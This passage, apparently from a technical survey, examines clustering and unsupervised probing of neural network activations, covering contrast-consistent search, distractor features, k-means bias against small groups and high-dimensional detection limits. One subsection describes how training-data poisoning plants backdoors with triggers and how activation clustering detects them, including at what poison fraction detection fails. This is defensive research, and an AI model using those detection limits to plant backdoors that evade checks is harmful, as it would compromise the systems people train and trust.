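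One version of the method finds the first principal component of these differences and splits them at zero. The main version, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations. The probe assigns each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ is the text ending with "Yes" and x⁻ the text ending with "No". The first term is small when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is small when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 50% every time.

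Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of the questions correctly. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that half the answers were yes, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS did more than reproduce what the model would have written. In one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

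The method does not determine which of the two clusters means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both labelings and kept the better one. This is harmless if the feature really is truth, but it also means that a bad clustering can't score below 50%.

### Bananas and sheds

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions, such as containing the letter q, can satisfy it. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 otherwise, and let a probe have p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

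A second theorem states that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. Neither theorem proves that CCS will find such a probe. A linear probe can only use directions that exist in the activations, and their strength and the training procedure determine which ones it learns.

Farquhar and colleagues studied this in practice by adding distracting features to the prompts. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and film reviews that the methods had to classify as positive or negative. They tested CCS, the first principal component and k-means with two clusters, and all three did well on ordinary prompts.

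In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". The accuracy for sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. K-means, the principal component and many of the CCS probes instead separated the prompts by the added word, some of the probes with 100% accuracy. Other CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

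The second, more realistic experiment added an opinion to the prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

In the third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she never gave an opinion on the text in question. For company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. K-means and the principal component mostly gave the right answer, although a plot of the activations showed separate groups for company texts and other texts.

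On questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues also found that accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. This makes it hard to tell which prompt elicits the model's knowledge. CCS and the principal component also gave the same answer more often than independent methods with their accuracies would, although only CCS uses the consistency condition. The results therefore seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs and the strength of the features.

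### Why shared words do not cancel

"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so subtracting one activation from the other should have removed it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that it can remain because a model may represent combinations of features along separate directions, including whether exactly one of two features is present.

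A simplified version of their argument uses three numbers that are either +1 or −1. Let e be +1 if the text ends by calling the review positive, r be +1 if the added word is "Banana", and t be +1 if the review really is positive. Suppose the activation is

x = eA + rB + erC + etT

with a fixed vector for each term. The product et is +1 when the text is true and −1 when it is false, so T is the direction the researcher wants. C is the direction for the combination of the label and the added word. Subtracting the activation for e = −1 from the one for e = +1 gives

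2A + 2rC + 2tT

The word's own direction B cancels, leaving C. If both words and both sentiments are equally common, subtracting the overall mean removes 2A and leaves 2rC + 2tT. Each remaining term splits the data in half, so the clustering separates the data along whichever of C and T is longer.

In the experiment with Alice's opinion, the product er indicates whether the sentiment word she used matches the one at the end of the text. Representing such repetition helps a model predict text. Farquhar and colleagues mention that this could explain their result, so the result does not prove that the model represents what Alice believes.

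CCS favours strong features for a related reason. Laurito and colleagues show that the differences between paired activations have high variance along a direction when the two activations in a pair lie far from zero on opposite sides. A probe is confident and consistent under roughly the same conditions, so directions with high variance tend to have a low loss.

### Normalising within clusters

If subtracting the overall mean leaves the distractor in place, subtracting a separate mean for each distractor group should remove it. The mean difference is 2A + 2C for the "Banana" pairs and 2A − 2C for the "Shed" pairs. Subtracting each mean from its own group leaves only 2tT.

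Laurito and colleagues do this without knowing the groups by using clustering a second time, in a method they call Cluster-Norm. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels every term that contains e and leaves rB. They cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, then centre and rescale the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. Finally, they apply CCS or the principal component as before. The table shows accuracy with Mistral-7B. The third task was to judge whether claims were true, and the last column shows the accuracy of a classifier trained with labels.

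| Task | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| | Principal component | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
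| Claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | CCS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | Principal component | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The method recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words. Laurito and colleagues used it only in training and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so the probes must have learned directions that work even when the distractor is present. When the distractor was Alice's opinion, the gain was large for CCS but almost zero for the principal component. The distractor did less harm in these models than in the original experiments, and they could not reproduce the result about companies on the three models they tried.

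Cluster-Norm did not change the effect of the prompt. Accuracy on the claims was higher when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith, whether or not Cluster-Norm was applied. Every text had the same introduction, so there was no varying distractor to remove. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot distinguish what a model knows from what it attributes to a character it is simulating.

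The method assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the answer. In the simplified example, a model that reads a review probably also represents its sentiment directly, which adds a term tS to both activations. The averages then contain rB + tS. If S is long enough, the clustering separates positive from negative reviews, and 2tT becomes part of each cluster's mean. Normalising within the clusters would then remove the feature the researcher was looking for. Laurito and colleagues note this assumption and say that it seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation.

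A later test, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. Llama 3.1 8B received pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. In some prompts, a professor endorsed the answer from one randomly chosen solution. On these prompts, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and Cluster-Norm did not noticeably improve CCS or the principal component. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

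Canavan and colleagues do not explain why it failed. The distractor may have been too varied to form clusters. "Banana" and "Shed" are the same two words in every prompt, but the professor gives a different number for each problem, and only comparing that number with the two solutions shows which one he supports.

They also tested statements by politicians, which had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. When it asked whether the statement was correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better, including those of a probe trained with labels on easy number comparisons. The exceptions were combinations of many principal components, which can use features weaker than the first, but even these did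 not work reliably on the other datasets.

Researchers can keep a known distractor constant, for example by giving every prompt the same last word. Its p(1 − p) is then zero, so it can't affect the split however strong it is. Distractors nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Labels would reveal them, but as Canavan and colleagues point out, these methods are most useful where reliable labels don't exist, so a failure there could go unnoticed.

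## Groups of very unequal size

The factor p(1 − p), which makes a two-way split ignore rare features, also makes k-means ignore rare groups. For two clusters with n₁ and n₂ points, the k-means objective J equals a constant minus

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

so k-means looks for centroids that are far apart, but also for a large product n₁n₂. If 100 points split 50 to 50, the product is 2,500. If they split 1 to 99, it is only 99, and the centroids have to be five times as far apart to make up for it. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, uses this form of the objective to explain the uniform effect, the tendency of k-means to return clusters of similar size.

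Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, measured how unequal cluster sizes were by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. Clusters of 50, 100 and 150 points have a coefficient of about 0.4. In their experiments, k-means tended to return clusters with a coefficient between roughly 0.3 and 1.0. The figures in *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) suggest that this also holds for large k. With 256 to 4,096 clusters, the sizes in its experiments correspond to coefficients between 0.4 and 1.1. Nobody knows the true group sizes in most of that paper's datasets, so its results do not show that the sizes k-means returns are wrong.

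The uniform effect is acceptable for compression, because a group with 1% of the points can add only a limited amount to the average error. It becomes a problem when a researcher treats the clusters as a list of what the data contain.

### A group with 1% of the data

By the rule from the two elongated bands, separating two groups at distance D beats cutting both in half only if p(1 − p)D² is greater than (2/π)V. With V = 1, the groups have to be this many standard deviations apart:

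| Share of the smaller group | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 25 |

If the smaller of two groups holds 1% of the data and the groups are less than 8 standard deviations apart, k-means with two clusters gets a lower J by halving the large group than by separating the two groups. This happens even when the groups barely overlap. At 8 standard deviations, a boundary halfway between them puts 99.997% of the points on the correct side.

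For round groups the true threshold is slightly higher, about 8.9, because k-means can also cut the large group perpendicular to the line between the two centres. The small group then shares a cluster with the nearer part of the large group and pulls that cluster's centroid outwards. This cut lowers J more than one that ignores the small group.

Common scores may not reveal the mistake. Suppose 990 points belong to group A and 10 to group B, and k-means returns one cluster with 500 points from A and another with 490 from A and all 10 from B. If we label each cluster by its most common group, both are labelled A, and 99% of the points have the right label. The adjusted Rand index is 0.0004, which correctly shows that the clusters are almost unrelated to the groups. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy, a score for how mixed the clusters are, has a related bias towards algorithms that even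 out the cluster sizes.

### Raising k

With enough clusters, k-means gives the small group one of its own, because each further cut through the large group removes less variance than the last. Suppose the groups spread along one direction with standard deviation 1, and hardly at all in any other. To get its own cluster, the 1% group has to be at least 8.0 away from the large group with two clusters, 4.3 with three and 2.9 with four.

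Progress is slower when the large group is round and high-dimensional, because k-means can always cut it in a new direction. If k-means divides the large group symmetrically, the threshold is still about 4.2 with ten clusters.

Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, use measurements of 12,478 genes in 551 kidney tumours as an example. Three tumours lie visibly apart from the rest and could be a rare subtype. k-means with two clusters does not separate them, and with three it splits a large cluster instead. Because the three tumours are only 0.5% of the data, they would have to lie nearly 11 standard deviations from the rest for k-means to separate them rather than split the rest in half.

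The drawback of a large k is that it splits big groups into several clusters. Brodinova, Zaharieva and colleagues (2017), in *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data*, show this on a two-dimensional dataset with one large and two small groups. With three clusters, k-means mixes points from the large group into the small ones. With six, it finds both small groups exactly but splits the large one into four clusters, and nothing in the output distinguishes these four from the two that match real groups.

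Choosing k by a standard quality index can give worse results when clusters differ greatly in size. *Clustering Validation with The Area Under Precision-Recall Curves* (2023) tested such indices on artificial data in which one cluster held up to 90% of the points. As the sizes became less equal, several indices agreed less well with the true partition, although others were stable or improved.

### Word frequencies and sampling caps

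Learned representations are a hard case because words and concepts differ so much in frequency. In an idealised vocabulary of 1,000 words, where the nth most common word is 1/n as frequent as the first, the first word makes up 13% of the text and the last 0.013%. If each word formed its own group of activations, the coefficient of variation of the group sizes would be 5.3, far above any value Xiong and colleagues saw k-means produce. With 1,000 clusters, k-means would tend to split the groups for common words and merge those for rare ones.

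Frequency also affects where the groups lie. For each token, Abrahao averaged the activations that come just before it. These averages tend to lie closer to the overall mean for frequent tokens than for rare ones, with rank correlations between frequency and distance of −0.25 to −0.38 in all 14 models. Some of this could be an artefact, because an average over only 50 activations, the minimum in the study, contains noise that pushes it away from the overall mean. If 85% of the variance is between activations that precede the same token, this noise adds 1.7% of the total variance to the squared distance, while real differences between tokens add about 15%. Frequent tokens also pull the overall mean towards their own averages.

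Rare tokens are slightly easier to isolate because they are farther away, but not nearly enough to offset their small numbers. A group 100 times rarer has to be about ten times as far away to contribute as much to the k-means objective.

The relation can also create patterns among clusters. When Abrahao grouped the token averages into ten categories, categories that were more frequent in the text had centroids closer to the overall mean in every model (average correlation −0.61). Shuffling the category labels among tokens of similar frequency still gave −0.44, so most of the pattern comes from the frequencies of individual tokens and would appear with nearly any grouping.

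Cluster size can mean the number of different tokens or the number of times they occur. For these categories, it means the number of different tokens. k-means received one average per token, so "the" counted once, and so did a token with 50 occurrences.

Sampling caps have a similar effect. LACOAT, for example, kept at most 20 contexts per word. If the most common of the 1,000 words above occurs 10,000 times and the rarest ten times, a cap of 20 reduces the ratio between them from 1,000 to 2. The coefficient of variation across all 1,000 word counts falls from 5.3 to 0.2, which suits k-means much better.

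However, cluster sizes no longer measure frequency. Under a cap of 20 tokens per word, a cluster with 500 tokens contains at least 25 different words, and its size mostly reflects how many words express the concept. A cluster of chemical elements could be larger than a cluster of negations, even though negation is far more common in text. To measure how often a concept occurs, a researcher can cluster the capped sample and then assign an uncapped sample of tokens to the finished clusters.

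### When the network merges rare classes itself

Unequal frequencies can also change the representation before clustering. In neural collapse with equally common classes, the class means end up equally far apart. Theoretical work that Abrahao cites shows that this symmetry breaks when some classes are much rarer than others. In the extreme case, called minority collapse, the weight vectors that score the rare classes become identical. The network then gives those classes the same score on every input, and the training loss no longer pushes their activations apart.

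Unlike the uniform effect, minority collapse can't be undone by changing k or the algorithm. If two rare classes have identical activations, nothing in those activations distinguishes the classes. A missing cluster can therefore mean either that the method failed to find a group or that the network never separated it. Training a classifier on labeled activations from the two classes and testing it on new inputs can show which explanation is right.

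It is unclear how far the theory applies to language models. Results on unbalanced classifiers suggest that common classes should get longer weight vectors. But for categories of tokens, Abrahao found that the length depended mainly on how many different tokens a category contained. Categories with more tokens tended to have a shorter average weight vector in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and number of categories.

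### A small cluster as a warning sign

One application relies on cluster sizes directly. An attacker who can add examples to a network's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger. For example, the attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

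Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a way to find the added examples. They reasoned that the network classifies a real speed limit sign by its own features, but a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. The two should therefore produce different activations despite having the same label. The method has five steps:

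1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, and separate them by class.
3. Reduce the activations of each class to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
4. Split each class in two with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned. The simplest rule suspects a cluster if it is smaller than the largest share of the class that an attacker could plausibly have added.

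On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned examples, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from genuine examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation came from what the network had learned. Clustering activations was 100% accurate on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poisoned examples, and on film reviews with 10% poisoned examples, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

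k-means returns two clusters for clean classes too, and this is where the uniform effect helps. A clean class with no strong subgroups should split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison should split 15 to 85. This is mostly what Chen and colleagues found, but two clean classes of digits split 30 to 70. A class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71, so the size rule could not have told these cases apart.

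The uniform effect also limits how little poison the method can detect. If the component analysis rescales its ten dimensions to equal variance, as standard versions do, k-means will separate the poisoned examples from the genuine ones only if the difference between the two groups accounts for more than 64% of the variance along the line between them. This requires a distance of at least 4.4 standard deviations if the poisoned examples make up 10% of the class, and 13.3 if they make up 1%. At smaller distances, splitting the class in half would give a lower k-means error, and the class would pass the size rule as clean. The main experiments used at least 10% poison. On traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with less, but less may be enough for other networks and triggers.

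For the last step, they preferred instead to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the examples in that cluster. Genuine examples should mostly get their given label, and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. The ratio of the first outcome to the second was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. This method takes more computation but does not depend on cluster size. It still works only if k-means has separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones, and later work found that poisoned examples need not form a separate cluster.

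### Hidden subgroups within a class

Rare groups also matter when they occur naturally. A well-known classifier of chest X-rays was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so the model did worse on patients who had not yet been treated. The labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, and the average accuracy hid the difference.

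In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used clustering to find such subgroups without subgroup labels. They trained an image classifier on the coarse classes, reduced the dimension of its activations, and clustered each class separately. They then trained a second classifier to do as well as possible on the worst cluster instead of on average.

k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters in their data, even well-separated ones. This defeated the purpose, because the small clusters were frequently the ones on which the classifier did badly. The researchers therefore used more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

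The filter is important because tiny clusters can have high error rates by chance. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 10% of all inputs, and someone divides the inputs at random into clusters of ten. Each cluster has a 7% chance of containing at least three errors, which is an error rate of 30% or more. Among 50 such clusters, there is a 97% chance that at least one has an error rate that high.

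Averaged over four image tasks, the second classifier reduced the error rate on the worst true subgroup by 22%. The same training method reduced it by 51% when given the true subgroup labels. The clusters were therefore useful, but they gave less than half the improvement that the true labels did.

Sohoni and colleagues found that subgroups are often separable in the activations, which seems to conflict with a result from the backdoor study. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned examples, k-means still separated poisoned from genuine examples almost perfectly and did not split the class by digit. They suggest that the network never had to learn the differences between the three digits. But with only two clusters, k-means could split the examples only by their largest difference, which was whether they were poisoned. The digits may well have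 been separable too. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found that the original classes were separable when they clustered the variation left inside collapsed groups.

### What the remedies cost

Unlike k-means, a Gaussian mixture has a parameter for each group's share of the data. Suppose a round group with 1% of the data lies 5 standard deviations from the rest, and both methods already have the correct centres. k-means puts the boundary halfway between the centres. The small cluster then contains 99% of the small group, but 38% of the cluster's members come from the large group. The mixture puts the boundary closer to the small group. The small cluster then contains 94% of the small group, and 3% of the cluster's members come from the large group.

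It is hard to get the mixture to place a component on the 1% group. If training starts from ten randomly chosen points, there is a 90% chance that none of them belongs to that group. Starting from k-means centroids carries over the uniform effect, the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size. These starting points may be why mixtures also missed small clusters in the experiments by Sohoni and colleagues.

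Soft assignment does not help if the method doesn't model each group's share of the points. Fuzzy c-means is a version of k-means in which every point belongs to every cluster to some degree. According to *Exploring the uniform effect of FCM clustering*, it also tends to produce clusters of similar size. A report cited by He says this tendency is even stronger than in k-means.

Density methods separate groups at a gap between them, regardless of how many points lie on each side. In one dimension, the distance needed for such a gap rises from 2 standard deviations for groups of equal size to about 4.1 when one group holds only 1% of the data, because the tail of the large group can fill the gap. That is still less than half of the 8.9 that k-means needs for round groups. However, HDBSCAN cannot return a group smaller than its minimum cluster size.

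Some density methods handle unequal group sizes better than others. Mean-shift moves every point towards the densest region nearby and groups the points that arrive at the same place. *Stochastic Mean-Shift Clustering* (2025) found that when one group was much larger than the others, standard mean-shift tended to put everything into a single cluster. One of the study's two quality scores rose as this happened.

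Average linkage, the agglomerative method that Liétard and colleagues compared with k-means, has the opposite bias. *A Data Distribution View of Clustering Algorithms* (Wu, Chen and Xiong, 2009) reports coefficients of variation between 1.0 and 2.5 for the sizes of its clusters. Liétard and colleagues took the method's higher scores in grouping different nouns as evidence that BERT's groups are not round. If some concepts are much more common than others, average linkage could also have scored higher because it allows clusters of very different sizes.

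Another approach is to start with far too many clusters and then merge them. Brodinova and colleagues start with k-means and repeatedly take the two clusters with the closest members. They check whether the nearest point of each cluster would fit into the other, meaning that the data around that point is about as dense as the data around its neighbours in the other cluster. If both points pass, the clusters merge. The process stops when no pair passes, so the user does not have to know the number of groups. The starting number of clusters still matters. If it is too low, small groups are already mixed with others, and if it is too high, each cluster has too few points to judge its density. Methods of this kind often take time proportional to the square of the number of points, as He notes, which is a serious obstacle with millions of activations.

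It is also possible to change the k-means objective. For two clusters, Keefe and Marron minimise

(S₁/n₁ᵍ + S₂/n₂ᵍ) / (T₁/n₁ᵍ + T₂/n₂ᵍ)

where S is the sum of squared distances from a cluster's points to their own centroid, and T the sum of squared distances from the same points to the overall mean. With g = 0, this is the ordinary k-means objective as a share of the total variance. A larger g gives more weight to small clusters. For round groups in two dimensions, g = 0.5 lowers the distance at which isolating a 1% group beats halving the data from 8.0 to about 3.1 standard deviations. But at g = 1, the method tends to pick off one or two outliers whether or not the data contain any groups. Keefe and Marron recommend trying 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

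Equilibrium k-means, the method He proposes, makes centroids repel one another indirectly. Each point contributes to the objective a weighted average of its squared distances to all centroids, with nearer centroids weighted more heavily. As a result, a point attracts its nearest centroid but can repel one that is somewhat farther away. A large group has more points repelling extra centroids, so it is less likely to end up with several. On 4 artificial and 16 real datasets, the method performed about as well as the methods it was compared with when the groups were similar in size, and better when they were not. The user still has to choose the number of clusters and how quickly the weights fall with distance.

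The detection limit depends on the data as well as the method, so a researcher can measure it by adding a known group to the sample. For example, they could add activations from 50 sentences in a language absent from the sample and check whether the pipeline puts them in their own cluster. If it does not, failing to find other groups of similar size and distance from the rest of the data is not evidence that the model lacks them.

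## High dimension and low-dimensional maps

The separation thresholds for unequal groups assumed enough data points to make chance variation in the sample negligible. That assumption often fails in activation spaces because every dimension adds noise to every distance.

Suppose points are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of d independent dimensions. The squared distance between two points averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The distance is therefore close to √(2d), and its standard deviation stays near 1 however large d becomes. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25 and none is below 20. In high dimensions, all the other points are almost equally far from any given point, so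 a little noise can change which one is nearest.

This loss of contrast, or distance concentration, can hide groups that hardly overlap. If two such clouds in BERT's 768 dimensions have centres 5 standard deviations apart, a boundary halfway between the centres puts 99.4% of the points on the correct side. But the squared distance averages 1,536 between two points from the same group and 1,561 between two points from different groups, each with a standard deviation of about 80. If we draw one pair of each kind, the pair from the same group is farther apart 41% of the time.

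This most affects methods that compare single points, such as single linkage and HDBSCAN. k-means compares points with centroids, which are less noisy because averaging removes much of the noise. The centroid of 1,000 points from one group is typically only 0.9 standard deviations from the true centre, so k-means can separate the two groups well once its centroids are roughly in place.

Concentration also makes the silhouette score hard to interpret. In the example, the true partition into two groups has a silhouette of only about 0.008, out of a maximum of 1. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) reports silhouettes between 0.003 and 0.075 for k-means clusters of a language model's input embeddings, which also have 768 dimensions. It uses the scores only to compare embeddings with each other, not as evidence of well-separated clusters. This is sensible because scores this low can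 occur whether or not the data contains distinct groups.

The problem is milder when most of the variation lies in a few directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the effective number of dimensions is

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

and for Gaussian data the standard deviation of the squared distances is √(2/d_eff) times their mean. With 768 equal variances, this is 5%. If ten directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 758 share the rest, d_eff is about 12 and the figure rises to 40%. Nielsen and colleagues did not find concentration in every case when they measured distances between language model representations, and low effective dimension is one possible reason. More contrast does not guarantee better clusters, though, since a single dominant coordinate can produce it.

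### Hubs

A point's k-occurrence is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average k-occurrence is always k, but in high dimensions the counts can be very uneven, with some points, called hubs, among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

Hubs tend to lie slightly closer to the overall mean than other points. In the 768-dimensional cloud, two typical points are 39 apart, but a point exactly at the mean would be only 28 from a typical point, so it would be the nearest neighbour of practically all of them. On a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. Points less close to the mean can also be hubs. With 10,000 points and k = 10, a point whose squared distance from the mean is two standard deviations below average appears in about 90 neighbour lists instead of 10.

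A hub has no special similarity to the points that list it as a neighbour. Those points can come from different groups, so the hub can link these groups in any method that builds a nearest-neighbour graph, including spectral clustering. Nielsen and colleagues found such nuisance hubs when comparing language model representations with each other, and they recommend correcting for hubs before relying on these distances. One type of correction rescales each distance by how close the two points are to their other neighbours.

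Some hubs are not artefacts. When the same study ranked possible next tokens by the probability a model gave them, the hubs were common tokens such as "the" and "and". One of the models, Pythia, predicted the next token correctly 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not.

### Groups too faint to detect

With enough noise, groups in the data can be undetectable. Banks, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, calculated the threshold for this in an idealised case. The data contain k groups of equal size, each a round Gaussian cloud with the same variance, and the centres lie in random directions. There are α data points per dimension. The separation ρ is the squared distance of a group's centre from the overall mean, divided by the noise variance in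 one dimension.

Spectral methods, such as principal component analysis, look for directions with more variance than noise alone would produce. The k centres span k − 1 directions around their mean, so the differences between groups add ρ/(k − 1) to the variance along each of those directions. But a finite sample of pure noise also has some directions with more variance than others. If the noise variance is 1, the largest variance in the sample is about (1 + 1/√α)². The groups become visible only when ρ/(k − 1) exceeds 1/√α, or

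ρ√α > k − 1

With k = 100 and α = 25, ρ must exceed 99/5 = 19.8. In 768 dimensions, α = 25 means 19,200 points, or 192 per group. At the threshold, two centres are about 6.3 standard deviations apart, so someone who knew the centres could tell any two groups apart with 99.9% accuracy. Yet just below the threshold, the largest variance is about 1.44, the same as for noise alone, and the leading principal components contain no information about the groups.

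Four times as many points would halve the required ρ. Fewer groups would also lower it considerably. With ten groups and the same 19,200 points, ρ only has to exceed 1.8, which puts the centres about 2 standard deviations apart. High dimension therefore mainly makes it hard to find many groups with limited data.

Banks, Moore and colleagues also proved bounds that apply to any method, however long it runs. For k = 100 and α = 25, detection is impossible when ρ is below 6.0 and possible when it is above 17.8. Spectral methods fail between 17.8 and 19.8, even though the groups are detectable in principle. The gap is much wider with only one data point per dimension, where detection is possible above 52 but spectral methods work only above 99.

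*Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues, 2016) calls such a range the hard phase. According to the paper's calculation, the hard phase exists whenever there are more than 4 + 2√α groups, or more than 14 at α = 25. The calculation uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. In the hard phase, an exhaustive search through all partitions would do better than chance, but no known algorithm does so in a reasonable time, including ordinary k-means run more times.

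There is good evidence that no efficient algorithm can find groups close to the theoretical limit in high dimension. *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2024) studies data with at least as many dimensions as points. It proves that the exact k-means solution, if someone could compute it, would find groups close to that limit, but that low-degree polynomials of the data cannot find them for a range of separations above it. Such polynomials can imitate many of the best efficient algorithms, so their failure suggests, but does not prove, that all efficient algorithms fail in that range. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the result to data with more points than dimensions.

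Spectral methods can fail even with unlimited data. *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) gives an example with groups in opposite pairs. In two dimensions, the centres would be at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The variance is the same in every direction, so the principal components contain no information about the groups. K-means can still find the four groups in two dimensions, but with 768 such pairs in 768 dimensions, a method that first reduces the dimension has no good directions to choose. Whitening causes the same problem in any data, because it makes the variance equal in every direction. Carpentier and Verzelen designed an algorithm for their example that uses more than variances and correlations, but their proof that it works covers only a special case.

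For round groups, the gap between what is possible and what is practical nearly closes once there are very many points. When the covariances are unknown, another gap remains, which Even and colleagues (2025) credit to work from 2017 and 2023. For example, if thin, flat groups are stacked along an unknown direction, the data as a whole may look like a single round cloud from almost every other direction. An algorithm then has little to guide it towards the direction that separates the groups.

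The exact thresholds should not be applied to activations, because real groups differ in size and shape, their centres are not in random directions, and an activation can contain several features at once. Detection is easier if most of the variance lies in a few dimensions, since the number of points per effective dimension is then much higher than α indicates. Irrelevant variance in a few directions can make detection harder. The basic formula also assumes far fewer groups than dimensions, whereas Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters in 768 dimensions. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026) investigates the case where groups greatly outnumber dimensions. Searching for many groups in activations still requires far more data than searching for a few, and finding none may only mean that the sample was too small.

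### Clustering a map

Researchers often try to avoid high-dimensional distances by mapping the data to a few dimensions and running HDBSCAN on the map. They make the map with t-SNE or UMAP, which are best known for plotting data in two dimensions. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026), for example, reduces 384-dimensional text embeddings this way, explicitly to counteract distance concentration.

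t-SNE works in four steps:

1. For each point i, turn the squared distances to all other points into neighbour probabilities that sum to 1. The probability for point j is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σᵢ²)).
2. Choose σᵢ so that the probabilities spread over a given effective number of neighbours, which the user sets as the *perplexity*.
3. Average the probability that i gives to j and the one that j gives to i, so that each pair has one similarity.
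4. Place the points on the map, where similarity is proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance), and move them until the similarities on the map match the original ones as closely as possible.

UMAP works similarly. Its *n_neighbors* parameter sets how many neighbours determine the local scale, and *min_dist* controls how tightly it packs points on the map.

The local scale in step 2 removes differences in density. If one group is ten times as spread out as another but otherwise identical, each of its points gets a σᵢ ten times as large. The neighbour probabilities within the two groups are then the same, and the map tends to draw them at the same size. HDBSCAN run on the map therefore loses density information that it would have used in the original space.

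Large distances are also lost. Before normalisation, a point 10σᵢ away gets a weight of about 10⁻²², and a point 20σᵢ away gets about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are effectively zero, so the distance between two groups on the map is a poor guide to how far apart they were originally.

Adding the same number to all squared distances also leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Squared distances of 1 and 3 therefore give the same probabilities as 101 and 103, even though the second distance is 73% larger than the first in one case and 1% larger in the other. This helps in high dimensions, where independent noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE cancels that shared amount but not the random variation around it.

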